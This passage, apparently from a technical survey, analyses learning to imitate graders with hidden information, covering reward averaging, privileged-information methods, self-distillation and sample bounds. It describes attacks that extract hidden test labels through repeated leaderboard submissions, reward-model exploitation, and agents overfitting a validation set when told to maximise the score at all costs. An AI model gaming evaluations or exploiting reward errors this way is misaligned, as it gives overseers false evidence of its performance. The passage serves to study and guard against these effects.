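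The two rewards have different effects on the model when it can learn the secret from the verdicts. If training repeats the same Django task many times, the model eventually learns from real verdicts to return "0-0-0" there, though this won't help on the next task. If one unpublished rubric settles every open choice, the model learns the rubric from real verdicts, and this does help on other tasks. An imitator that hasn't learned the rubric keeps giving the conventional choice a reward of 0.6, even if the evaluator rejects that choice every time under the rubric.

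A model trained on the imitator's scores is optimized for the average of many possible graders, which may match none of them. In the coding example, every real test gives one patch 1 and the other 0, while the average gives 0.6 and 0.4. When graders give marks instead of pass/fail verdicts, averaging can even change which answer scores highest. Suppose half of the possible rubrics reward brevity and half reward thoroughness. A short answer scores 10 under the first kind and 0 under the second, a long answer scores the reverse, and a medium answer scores 6 under both. The averages are 5, 5 and 6, so the model learns to write medium answers, which no rubric ranks first. If the model can't find out which rubric applies, a medium answer still has the highest expected score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting human ratings by least squares averages over hidden context in this way,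 although learning from pairwise comparisons can give a different ranking.

Training on η also reduces variety. Before training, four attempts at an open task include a passing patch 94% of the time, and running the hidden tests will find it. After training, all four attempts make the same conventional choice, so they pass or fail together. The figure drops to 60%, even though any single attempt is more likely to pass than before.

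*Proof-Carrying Cognition* cites a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that when a model trains against a fixed reward model, the reward keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls. The decline comes from errors in the reward model, which training exploits, and not from hidden information. With an exact η, the average score of a model's submissions would equal their true pass rate, so the model could raise its score only by passing more often.

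Shum and colleagues show how much these errors matter. They compared two verifiers that looked almost equally good at selection, raising the share of tasks solved by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When used as rewards in reinforcement learning, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The failing verifier was about three times worse calibrated. It was also worse at ranking successful attempts above failed ones, scoring 0.095 lower overall on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, whereas reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt.

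Shum and colleagues then trained the same coding model with different rewards. On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved 51.8% of tasks when rewarded on real test results alone and 54.8% when the reward also included the verifier's score. With the verifier's score alone, the model improved faster at first but did worse later, which they attribute to inaccuracies in the scores. In the combined reward, a solved task earns 1 plus the score and a finished but unsolved one earns only the score. An unsolved attempt therefore can never earn more than a solved one, and the verifier's score ranks attempts within each group. This may be the most sensible use of an imitator when real verdicts are available, though the experiment can't separate the effect of hidden test details from that of ordinary prediction error.

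### When the average is enough

The mean of η(x) over a set of submissions is their expected pass rate, however uncertain each verdict is. For 1,000 open submissions that made the conventional choice, the best imitator predicts 600 passes. If each task's test is chosen independently, the actual number will usually be within about 30 of that. But if one hidden rubric decides every verdict, the number will be either 0 or 1,000. The prediction of 600 is then right only as an average over the rubrics that might have applied, and a larger sample doesn't make the predicted rate more accurate.

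Ranking by the chance of passing also needs only η. A team with time to review 100 of 1,000 patches will get the most passing ones, on average, by taking those with the highest η. The team can also set a threshold based on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If accepting a bad patch is nine times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the team should accept only patches with η above 0.9, which excludes every open item in the coding stream.

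A score of 0.6 can't certify a single patch, because it leaves open whether that patch passes. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) accepts substitutes such as textual similarity as rewards when code can't be run, but advises against treating them as evidence of correctness.

Even a machine-checked proof may not show that a repair resolves the issue. *SWE-Proof* (2026) asked language models to repair real software and prove that the repairs meet a formal specification. Its worked episodes come from two Django tasks, one of them the date-widget crash. In one episode, the specification covered only two of the three cases the task required, so the issue remained unresolved despite a valid proof. The paper notes that "proving harder" can't recover a distinction that the specification leaves out.

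If the imitator has already narrowed the candidates, a few runs of the real grader can distinguish between those that remain. The survey suggests this approach for long repair jobs, where running code is resource-intensive, with less demanding signals guiding the selection and execution used as an occasional check. For the two patches for an open task, a single run of the hidden test is enough, because if the conventional patch fails, the other one passes.

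## Does seeing the hidden information during training help?

Developers who train an imitator often have access to the hidden information. They can open the test files behind past verdicts, although the finished imitator must predict new verdicts without them. Researchers call information that is available during training but not when the model is in use *privileged information*.

Seeing the hidden information during training can help an imitator learn from fewer examples. But when that information is new for each task, training on it can't lower the irreducible error, because the trained imitator still sees only x.

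### Marking the hard examples

Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist introduced this way of learning in 2009. Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, retell one of their examples, in which the task is to predict the outcome of an operation three months later. The prediction can use only what doctors know before the operation, but the records of past patients also cover what happened during and after it.

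Vapnik and Vashist's algorithm, SVM+, extends the support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Real data rarely separate cleanly, so the ordinary machine gives each training example a *slack*, the amount by which it falls short of the correct side of the margin. It then trades a wide margin against a small total slack. Each slack is a separate unknown, whereas SVM+ makes them all follow from one simple function of the privileged information:

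slack of example i = a · zᵢ + b

The finished classifier doesn't contain z. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of recent work on language models, Robert and Qader (2026) conclude that privileged information is there to help a student learn, not to give the student something to copy.

Suppose two patches in the coding stream fix the same bug equally well, but the hidden test rejects one. A learner that sees only the verdicts may search the rejected patch for a flaw that isn't there. Seeing the test file lets the learner discount the rejection, because the file shows that it depended on a detail the task didn't specify.

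### From 1/√n to 1/n

*Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2024) explains the gain that this method promised. The guaranteed limit on excess error shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, if some available rule fits the training data perfectly, but only like 1/√n if none does. Ignoring constants, coming within one percentage point of the best rule takes about 100 examples at the faster rate and 10,000 at the slower one.

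Unavoidable mistakes slow learning down because they make it harder to tell which rule is better. Suppose one rule is never wrong and another is wrong 1% of the time. The probability that the worse rule makes no mistakes in 500 examples is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so 500 examples are almost always enough to tell them apart. If the rules are instead wrong 12% and 13% of the time, the worse one makes five more mistakes on average in 500 examples, but chance typically moves each count by about seven. If z identifies the mistakes that no rule could avoid, the learner can set them aside, which makes the second comparison as easy as the first. The better rule will still be wrong on 12% of new items on average.

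The fast rate comes with strict conditions. Vapnik and Izmailov proved it for a learner that receives the true slacks, which a real teacher is unlikely to have. When SVM+ has to estimate the slacks from z, Provodin and colleagues list two requirements: the functions of z must form a simpler class than the functions of x, and learning from z must itself converge faster than 1/√n. The proof covers only the kernel methods that support vector machines use, so it doesn't carry over to neural networks.

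Sharoni and Sabato examined the simplicity requirement in a related method. The learner chooses a classifier that reads x and a second function that reads z and marks training examples to ignore. The loss on an example is 1 if the classifier gets it wrong or the second function marks it, and 0 otherwise. They measured the complexity of each class of functions by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Pechyony and Vapnik had claimed in 2010 that the combination's VC dimension is the sum of the two classes' dimensions. Sharoni and Sabato disproved this with an example in which each class has dimension d and the combination has dimension 3d.

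They also proved that the combined dimension is never more than about 14 times the sum of the two plus one. Their main conclusion is that worst-case guarantees can't improve on ordinary learning unless the class of functions on z is at least about as simple as the class on x. This matters for graders because a test file can be thousands of lines long, so a guarantee of faster learning would need a very simple function of that file, such as whether it checks for a value the task description never mentions.

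### Learning from a better-informed teacher

In 2016 Lopez-Paz and colleagues combined privileged information with distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. In their method, *generalised distillation*, a teacher first learns to predict the label from x and z. A student that sees only x then trains on a weighted mix of the true labels and the teacher's probabilities. The hope is that a probability such as 0.7 carries more information per example than a pass or fail label.

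Provodin and colleagues repeated one of the original simulations with larger training sets. Each x had 50 random features, z was a weighted sum of them, and the label depended on whether z plus some random noise was above zero. The accuracies were:

| Training examples | Model that sees z when predicting | Distilled student | Student trained without z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% | 95% | 87% |
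| 500 | 95% | 95% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

With distillation, the student needed about 1,800 fewer examples but reached the same final error rate. The last 5% of errors come almost entirely from noise that can't be predicted from x or z. This case is also unusually favourable because x determines z exactly, so the student only had to learn the weights.

In other published experiments, Provodin and colleagues closed the gap by training the ordinary model for longer or by replacing z with a constant. They then tried current methods on four real datasets, from areas including online retail, healthcare and aeronautics, and found no improvement over models that ignored z. They conclude that there is no solid evidence that knowledge passes from z to the student. That seems too strong for the simulation above, where knowledge clearly did pass at 200 examples,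 although the benefit required a clean signal and very little data.

Generalised distillation has a further problem when the grader is consistent. A perfect teacher that reads the hidden test outputs the verdict itself, 1 or 0, so the student learns nothing it couldn't have learned from the verdicts. A less noisy label, such as 0.6 on an open item, would be more useful. But a teacher can supply it only by averaging over the tests that might have applied, and reading the actual test doesn't reveal the others.

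### A model that teaches itself

In 2026 privileged information became a common tool for training language models to reason. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the student and teacher are copies of the same model, but the teacher's prompt contains a reference solution as well as the question. The student reads the question and writes an attempt. At each point in that attempt, the teacher computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

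Learning from the teacher is attractive for its efficiency, because the teacher gives feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning typically gives one reward for a whole answer. Robert and Qader report that the original method used one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while a standard reinforcement-learning method used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. But each training step of the original method took about twice as long, so it reduced computing time less than it reduced tokens.

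The teacher here is a grader with hidden information, and the student is its imitator. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, worked out how much of the gap between them training can close. Let x be the question plus the text so far, and let r be the reference solution. The teacher gives token v the probability T_r(v), and the student gives it S(v). Let T̄(v) be the teacher's probability averaged over the solutions that might accompany x. The training loss at this point is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student:

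loss = E_r[ Σ_v T_r(v) log( T_r(v) / S(v) ) ]

Multiplying and dividing by T̄(v) inside the logarithm splits the loss in two:

loss = E_r[ Σ_v T_r(v) log( T_r(v) / T̄(v) ) ] + E_r[ Σ_v T_r(v) log( T̄(v) / S(v) ) ]

In the second sum, the logarithm doesn't depend on r, so averaging over r simply replaces T_r(v) with T̄(v). That sum is the divergence D(T̄‖S), which falls to zero when the student matches the averaged teacher. The first sum is, by definition, the mutual information between the next token and the reference solution. Averaged over x, the result is

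loss = D(T̄‖S) + I(Y;R|X)

where Y is the next token and R the reference solution. This is the earlier division of log loss into hidden information and noise, except that the noise has dropped out because the loss already allows for the teacher's own uncertainty.

For example, suppose half of the possible solutions start with algebra and half with geometry. The teacher assigns 90% probability to the opening its solution uses and 10% to the other. The best student assigns 50% to each, which leaves a loss of 1 − H(0.9), or about 0.53 bits. More training can't remove this loss as long as the student can't tell which solution the teacher has.

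Yang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads text and images. The gap between student and teacher shrank steadily when the teacher was a larger model with the same input. When the teacher was instead Qwen3-VL-8B itself, given a reference solution, the gap dipped in the first few steps and then levelled off near its starting value. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

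The student also began to mention a solution it couldn't see. In one attempt at a question about average prices, it assumed there were nine prices because "the reference solution" used nine, and later reconsidered its own result because the solution supposedly disagreed. Yang and colleagues call this *leakage*, and it became more frequent throughout 100 steps of training.

### Does the missing information explain the decline?

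The identity explains why a gap stops shrinking, but not why accuracy falls. Because I(Y;R|X) doesn't depend on the student's weights, the average training update is the same as if the student were learning directly from the averaged teacher.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the problem to individual updates. Each update uses a particular solution, so it differs from the average update by an amount that depends on that solution. These deviations average to zero, but they don't shrink as the student approaches T̄. The paper argues that they eventually dominate and lead the model to associate questions with particular solutions.

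The argument's weak point is that ordinary training has the same kind of noise. Even when an imitator has learned η = 0.6 exactly, each pass still pushes its estimate up and each fail pushes it down. This noise makes the model fluctuate around the best answer, and smaller updates or larger batches reduce the fluctuation. The paper argues, but does not prove, that the noise pushes the model steadily in a harmful direction. Its main comparison also used a learning rate ten times higher for self-distillation than for reinforcement learning, following each method's original settings. That difference alone could make self-distillation less stable.

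Another difficulty is that each training question has only one reference solution. The question therefore determines the solution within the training data, and a large enough student could memorise every pair and reduce its training loss to zero. Yang and colleagues reply that a student that can't work out the solution from the question should treat it as uncertain. This is reasonable for new questions, but it means the extra term limits performance on those questions rather than the training loss.

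But memorising is an unlikely cause of the early decline. The paper describes batches of 256 questions and a training set of about 123,000. If the diagnostic runs used the same settings, the model had seen about 5,000 questions when accuracy peaked and 26,000 after 100 steps, so it had little chance to see any question twice.

The averaged teacher, T̄, may better explain this leakage. Every teacher prompt contains a reference solution, so the teacher is likely to mention one whatever the solution is, and averaging over solutions doesn't remove these mentions. A student that matched T̄ perfectly would therefore also refer to a solution it can't see, and this leakage would come from the part of the loss that training can remove.

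The same may be true of a more harmful habit. According to Robert and Qader, several studies found that a teacher with the solution assigns lower probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which mark the points where a model reconsiders. The student learns to reconsider less, although it still needs to search for the answer. In one of these studies, Kaur and colleagues found that the scores of models trained to reason at length fell by up to 17% in relative terms. A teacher given a blank in place of the solution would help to separate the explanations, because it might still refer to a solution but would have none to convey.

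Yang and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles SVM+. Training encourages attempts that reach the correct final answer and discourages the rest, while the informed teacher only adjusts how much each token counts, by at most 20%. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 51.5% for the untrained model, 52.5% after self-distillation, 53.9% after reinforcement learning and 56.2% with the combined method. These results come from a single model, but they suggest that hidden information is more useful for weighting what the model learns from than for giving it a teacher to imitate.

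### How much does the solution add?

The gap between the student's and teacher's probabilities is a poor measure of missing information, because their prompts differ in other ways. Hossain and colleagues changed the student's prompt into the teacher's one step at a time, using a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Switching on the model's "thinking" format accounted for 55.0% of the gap. Adding an empty reference section and its instructions accounted for another 15.4%, and the content of the solution accounted for the remaining 29.6%. At 4 billion parameters, the content's share was 17.3%. The format is the same for every question, so a student could in principle learn its effect. The shares depend on the order of the changes, though they ranked in the same order under a second measure of distance.

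This is a problem for methods that treat disagreement as a sign of hidden information. In *DemoPSD*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) have the student follow the teacher less closely where the two models' probabilities differ more. They report better results than ordinary self-distillation on science questions. However, a large difference may reflect only the format of the prompt.

Hossain and colleagues also measured the solution's value by its effect on answers. They took the student's attempts at maths problems, cut them off at five points between 10% and 90% of their length, and had the model continue from there with different additions to its prompt. Starting from failed attempts, it reached the correct answer at these rates:

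| Added to the prompt | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Full reference solution | 77% | 67% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 59% |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | 32% | 37% |
| Empty reference section | 37% | 41% |
| Nothing (the student's own prompt) | 37% | 50% |

When it started from successful attempts, the smaller model reached the correct answer 99% of the time with the solution and 95% without it. The solution therefore helped mainly on attempts that never reached a correct answer. These made up about 70% of attempts, so most of the training took place on them.

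The full solution's advantage over the student's own prompt was 40 percentage points for the smaller model and 17 for the larger. Part of that drop comes from the teacher's format, which made the larger model worse. Compared with an empty reference section in the same format, the solution added 40 points for the smaller model and 26 for the larger. Hossain and colleagues also tested the reasoning with the final answer removed. On problems where the answer didn't appear elsewhere in the text, the benefit over the student's own prompt was 13 points for the smaller model and only 1 for the larger.

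These numbers don't measure irreducible error either, because the answer to a maths problem can be worked out from the problem itself. During training, 62% of the smaller model's attempts hit the length limit without an answer, and these made up about 86% of its failures. A solution in the prompt may therefore have helped mainly by letting the model finish sooner. The shrinking advantage alone doesn't show whether such a student lacks information or computation.

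Hossain and colleagues then trained only on attempts that reached the correct answer, and usually gave the teacher one of the student's own unsuccessful attempts instead of the reference solution. Average scores on three maths competitions rose by 3.6, 3.8 and 3.2 points for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, compared with 3.1, 2.0 and 0.1 points under standard self-distillation. With a larger training budget, however, the standard method gained 3.7 points at 4B and 2.2 at 8B, so part of the apparent decline in its gains with model size reflects how long it was trained.

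The new method generates about 16 times as many tokens, and it still needs the correct answers to choose which attempts to use. Even so, a teacher that usually saw no correct solution improved the student at least as much as one that did. Much of the benefit of self-distillation may therefore come from something other than the solution, such as the teacher's thinking format, which the student didn't have during training.

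### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

A teacher's success poorly predicts how much a student can learn from that teacher. Feng, Feng and Chen (2026) prove this in *PAST* using a game. A response is a string of zeros and ones that passes if all its digits are the same. The student chooses each digit by flipping a fair coin, so a ten-digit response passes with probability 2⁻⁹, or about 0.2%.

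The teacher sees the student's completed attempt, including the last digit, and gives that digit at every position. If the last digit is 1, the teacher writes ten ones, so it always passes. But the last digit is independent of everything the student wrote before it, so at each position the teacher recommends 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The averaged teacher is therefore also a fair coin, which the student already matches, so training changes nothing. In the identity above, D(T̄‖S) is zero and the mutual information is one full bit per digit.

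The failure comes entirely from the teaching, because the game has no hidden rule. A student could always pass by repeating its own first digit, which requires no extra information. Reinforcement learning could in principle find that strategy, but imitating this teacher never will. A privileged teacher can therefore create an irreducible gap in a task that the student could otherwise solve perfectly.

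Feng, Feng and Chen also identify what the student can still learn from the averaged teacher. Each possible next token has some probability of leading to eventual success if the student writes it and then continues as usual. A teacher helps if it moves probability towards tokens with a higher chance of success. This improvement is a weighted sum of the teacher's probabilities, so the averaged teacher's improvement equals the average improvement over all the hidden contexts. The student therefore benefits from changes that help on average, while changes that point in opposite directions in different contexts cancel out.

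In experiments on a 1.7B model, showing the teacher the student's completed attempt raised the average score by only 0.6 points over standard self-distillation. Training the teacher without showing it the attempt added 0.1. Doing both, with a penalty that kept the teacher's successful continuations close to what the student might write, added 5.6. In a single run on a 4B model, the combined method raised the average by only 0.8 points.

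### Cues the student can recover

The gap disappears when the privileged information r can be recovered from x. If r = f(x), each x has only one possible r, so averaging the teacher over r leaves it unchanged and I(Y;R|X) = 0.

In *ViCuR*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to questions about images and videos. Their teacher receives a written description of the relevant evidence, such as how two lines in a diagram are related, instead of the answer. The student sees the same diagram and could infer the relation from it. Tian, Liu and colleagues point out that real descriptions only approximate the ideal, because the person or model writing them may add something that the image doesn't determine.

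Averaged over seven benchmarks, the results were:

| Training | 2B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 60.8 |
| Self-distillation with answers | 44.9 | 58.2 |
| Self-distillation with visual cues | 46.1 | 59.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 48.5 | 65.4 |

Visual cues did better than answers at both model sizes, but the 8B model still scored lower than it had before training. The student trained with cues also had an extra component for gathering visual evidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cues. Removing the information gap may have helped, but it was not enough to make self-distillation competitive with reinforcement learning here.

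Robotics researchers had proposed a similar principle earlier. Robert and Qader describe a self-driving system in which one agent learned to drive with an exact map of the scene, and a second agent with only a camera learned to imitate the first. This worked because the camera image shows most of what the map contains. They conclude that privileged information helps only if the imitator can reconstruct it when working alone.

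That criterion depends on the student's ability as well as its input. Robert and Qader class the final answer to a maths problem as something the student can't reconstruct, although the problem determines it. They also report a comparison by Yu and colleagues, in which a stronger model taught a weaker one. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, the student scored 63.0 when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5 when the teacher had the final answer and 71.3 when it had step-by-step hints. An exam question usually determines its answer at least as fully as it determines any hints, so the hints probably worked better because the student could reconstruct them.

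## When can hidden information be learned from past verdicts?

How much an imitator can learn about hidden information from past verdicts depends on whether that information affects the verdicts and how long it stays the same. In the coding stream, one unpublished rubric might settle every open choice with a single rule, such as that the conventional choice always passes. One verdict on an open submission would then reveal the rule, and the best imitator's error on later submissions would fall from 12% to zero. If each task has its own hidden test, no single verdict can eliminate the error on later submissions.

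### How many verdicts a fixed secret takes

A real rubric would contain more than one ruling. With 20 yes-or-no rulings, the secret is k = 20 bits long, so there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible rubrics. The imitator can list them all but doesn't know which one the grader uses. A simple way to learn is to pick any rubric that agrees with every verdict so far and use it to predict the next ones.

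That rubric may still be the wrong one, so we need to know how many verdicts, m, make it reliable. Call a candidate bad if it gives the wrong verdict on more than a share ε of the stream. A bad candidate agrees with one randomly drawn verdict with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent ones with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are fewer than 2^k bad candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is below 2^k · e^(−εm). To keep that chance at or below δ, it is enough to have

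m ≥ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

*COS 511* (Schapire and Mittal, 2013) gives this result for any finite set of candidates. Course notes from the University of Washington state it in bits, and lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison credit it to Blumer and colleagues in 1987.

For a 20-bit rubric, a 1% error rate and 95% confidence, the formula gives (13.86 + 3.00) / 0.01, or about 1,700 verdicts. Each additional bit adds only about 69 verdicts, so a 200-bit rubric needs about 14,200.

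The bound is often loose because it must hold for every possible set of candidates. Suppose the 20 rulings divide the open 30% of the stream evenly, so that each governs 1.5% of submissions. Then 400 verdicts have about a 95% chance of including at least one for every ruling, which would give the imitator the whole rubric.

An imitator that predicts as it learns can also limit its total number of mistakes by always giving the verdict that most of the surviving rubrics would give. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of those rubrics, so the imitator makes at most 20 mistakes, however many verdicts it predicts. An imitator at the 12% floor, by comparison, makes an average of 120 mistakes in every 1,000 verdicts, no matter how long it learns.

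All of this assumes that the true rubric is on the imitator's list. A longer list is more likely to include it but requires more verdicts. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that when hypotheses take too many bits to specify, some wrong ones will fit the data by chance.

The derivation also assumes a consistent grader. If flaky tests flip 5% of results at random, no rubric will match every verdict, so the imitator has to keep the one with the fewest mismatches. A bad candidate then matches at least as many verdicts as the true one with probability at most (1 − 0.56ε)^m, so about 3,000 verdicts are enough. If the verdicts can depart from the candidates in any way, the guarantee is much weaker. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) gives the required number as (2/ε²) ln(2|C|/δ) for |C| candidates, or about 351,000 verdicts here. Even then, the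 imitator is only guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the best candidate.

The 1% error rate applies only to the stream that supplied the verdicts. A coding model in training may start to make choices that were rare in that stream, and the surviving rubrics may disagree about those choices. The bound also covers only the number of verdicts needed, not the computing time. Some secrets may be impossible to learn efficiently even when there are enough verdicts to determine them.

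### When the secret is new each time

Now suppose the grader flips a fair coin for every item and passes the item on heads. The next flip is independent of the item and of all earlier flips, so the pass probability is still 0.5 for an imitator that has seen the whole history. The imitator will be wrong half the time, however many verdicts it has seen. Collecting more verdicts never satisfies the sample bound, because m flips make up an m-bit secret. At a 1% error rate, the bound always requires at least 69 times as many verdicts as the imitator has.

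If the coin is biased, an imitator can learn the bias from past verdicts. In the coding stream, 1,000 verdicts on open submissions are enough to estimate the 60/40 odds to within about three percentage points. Further verdicts do not reduce the best imitator's error below 12%.

Many graders fall between these extremes:

| How long the secret lasts | Example | What past verdicts reveal | Where this helps |
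|---|---|---|---|
| All items | An unpublished rubric | The rubric's rulings, as items bring them up | Every later item, including new tasks |
| One task, many submissions | The hidden test file for one repair job | The details that this file demands | Other submissions for the same task; on new tasks, only the odds |
| One interaction | A user's unstated goal during a session | The goal, usually more clearly with each exchange | The rest of that interaction |
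| One verdict | A coin flip, or a reviewer's passing mood | The overall odds | Later items, but only through the odds |

The Django task, with its hidden requirement of "0-0-0", belongs in the second row. Anyone measuring an imitator's accuracy on such tasks should keep all submissions for a task on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise the imitator may seem able to predict hidden tests in general when it has only learned the ones it saw in training. A human grader's lasting preferences are more like a rubric, provided the imitator can identify which grader gave each verdict.

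### Reusing a hidden test set

Researchers have studied the case in the second row of the table for years in machine learning competitions, usually as a problem to prevent. Teams submit predicted labels for a published set of test items, and the organiser reports how many are correct without releasing the true labels. Because the true labels stay fixed, every score reveals something about them.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs no machine learning at all. For a task with two possible labels, the attacker:

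1. submits many random lists of labels;
2. keeps the lists that score at least 50%;
3. takes a majority vote of the kept lists on each item.

With 4,000 scored labels, a kept list gets only about 50.6% of them right on average. But the small advantages add up while the random errors partly cancel, so after 1,000 random submissions the majority vote should get about 61% right. In general, the attacker's advantage grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is now the number of submissions and n the number of scored labels.

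One simulation used 12,000 random labels, of which only 4,000 counted towards the score. The final submission did much better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000. The scores had revealed a fixed set of labels but no rule for predicting new ones.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. The proof that this works resembles the count of possible rubrics. If each improvement must be at least 0.01, for example, there can be only about 100 improvements, so the feedback can take relatively few forms. This limits how many final submissions the attacker could reach, and so the chance that one looks good by luck. The largest error in the reported best score is on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Under ordinary scoring, a hundredfold increase in submissions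 can make the error ten times as large, but under the Ladder it makes little difference.

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) reduces the error further, to about 1/n^0.4, by adding randomness to the method. It also shows that any further improvement would advance the best known results on the harder problem of estimating the score of every submission instead of only the best score.

In practice, competitors seem to learn much less about hidden test sets than such attacks allow. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) review the evidence in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models scored lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets mostly carried over. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign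 of substantial overfitting.

Blum and Hardt suggest a reason: researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the last one are in effect running the Ladder themselves. Bertran and colleagues tested this idea with AI research agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus. An agent could train models freely but was told only whether each one improved on the best so far. Across eight datasets, agents with this one-bit feedback did at least as well on fresh data as agents that saw full scores.

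Receiving only one bit per attempt also strictly limits what the agent can have learned. With 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, about 14 million possible histories lead to the seventh, which is less than 24 bits of information. For a validation set of 5,000 examples, the standard bound then guarantees with 95% confidence that the measured accuracy is within 4.7 percentage points of the true accuracy. The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues instead gave them the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the result on fresh data.

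The decision to keep or reject a model is also feedback. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly improve themselves against one benchmark, and accounts for this feedback by dividing the permitted error among all possible histories of decisions.

More detailed feedback leaks more hidden information. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) considers benchmarks that score several criteria, which users can weight as they like. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria exceeds a multiple of that logarithm, the test set must grow with the square root of the number of submissions. This is because a submission that sets no overall record can still be the best under some weighting, so many more submissions produce informative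 feedback.

They then attacked four language-model benchmarks using random rules for choosing which of two models should answer each question. In one version, the attacker saw a submission's overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, it saw a submission's scores on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on one. The attacker's final system ranked first on the reused questions in 48.5% of trials with overall scores and 95.2% with task scores, but it never ranked first on held-out questions.

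The attacks used up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. But an automated process could plausibly make that many submissions. The organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tasks is probably more like the attacks than like a researcher's occasional check, because it adjusts the model in response to every verdict.

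### Secrets that last for one interaction

When the hidden information changes between interactions but stays fixed within each one, the imitator starts each interaction without knowing it and becomes better informed later. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study this case for an imitator that copies an expert's actions in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*.

In the simplest example, one of five levers is correct for the whole episode, and only the expert knows which. After each pull, the imitator gets a signal indicating whether the lever was correct, but the signal is wrong with a fixed probability. If it is wrong 20% of the time, a positive signal multiplies the odds that the lever is correct by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Three positive signals in a row from the same lever raise the probability that it is correct from the initial 20% to 94%. If the signal is wrong exactly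 half the time, it carries no information, and no imitator can learn which lever is correct, however long the episode lasts.

A history that contains enough information may still mislead an imitator trained only on recordings of the expert. In those recordings, a pulled lever is almost always the correct one, so the imitator learns to treat past pulls as strong evidence of which lever is correct. When it acts alone, its first pull is a guess, but it treats that guess as if the expert had made it.

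Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 99% of the time and each of the four others 0.25% of the time. Seeing a pull multiplies the odds in favour of that lever by 0.99/0.0025, or 396, while a negative signal divides them by only 4. After one wrong guess and one negative signal, the imitator is more confident in its guess than before, so it pulls the same lever again. Swamy and colleagues call this latching. In one of their settings, such an imitator succeeded 20% of the time after 2,000 steps, no better than chance.

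The remedy is for the imitator to treat only the signals as evidence and ignore its own choices. It can learn to do this if training lets it act and then shows it what the expert would have done in the situations it reached. Swamy and colleagues prove that imitators trained this way can match the expert's average performance in the long run if the history eventually identifies the context and early mistakes are recoverable. In the lever example, interactive training worked whenever the signal carried any information. Training on recordings alone succeeded under some settings and failed under slightly different ones.

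They found a similar pattern in simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known only to the expert. Giving the imitator its last five steps of history sharply reduced its performance when it had trained on recordings, but did not sharply reduce it when it had trained through interaction. Each result comes from four runs.

An imitator of a grader could latch in the same way if it predicts a reviewer's verdicts over a long session and its earlier predictions are fed back to it as if the reviewer had given them. One wrong guess about the reviewer's standards could then reinforce itself. Keeping predicted verdicts separate from real ones avoids this.

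The context also has to last long enough to be useful. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) extends the problem to contexts that change during an episode. Swamy and colleagues note that a longer history doesn't improve the imitator's estimate if the context keeps changing and each value affects only one step, as when an evaluator uses new hidden information for each verdict.

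### A fixed secret that the labels never reveal

The sample bound assumes that the verdicts come from a grader that uses the secret. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) examines what happens when they don't. The name combines "natural language" with "probably approximately correct" learning, the theory behind the sample bound.

In Anahtarci's example, a developer wants a classifier for toxic comments and writes the instruction "label the comment toxic (1) or safe (0)". The developer wants only literal insults labelled toxic but doesn't specify this in the instruction. A language model that labels the training data may also label sarcasm as toxic, as in "That was a brilliant move, genius". If there are only two possible readings, the developer's intention is a single bit of hidden information that stays fixed. About 370 labels that followed the intended reading would be enough for 1% error at 95% confidence.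 But the labelling model would produce the same labels whichever reading the developer intended, so no number of them would reveal which reading that was.

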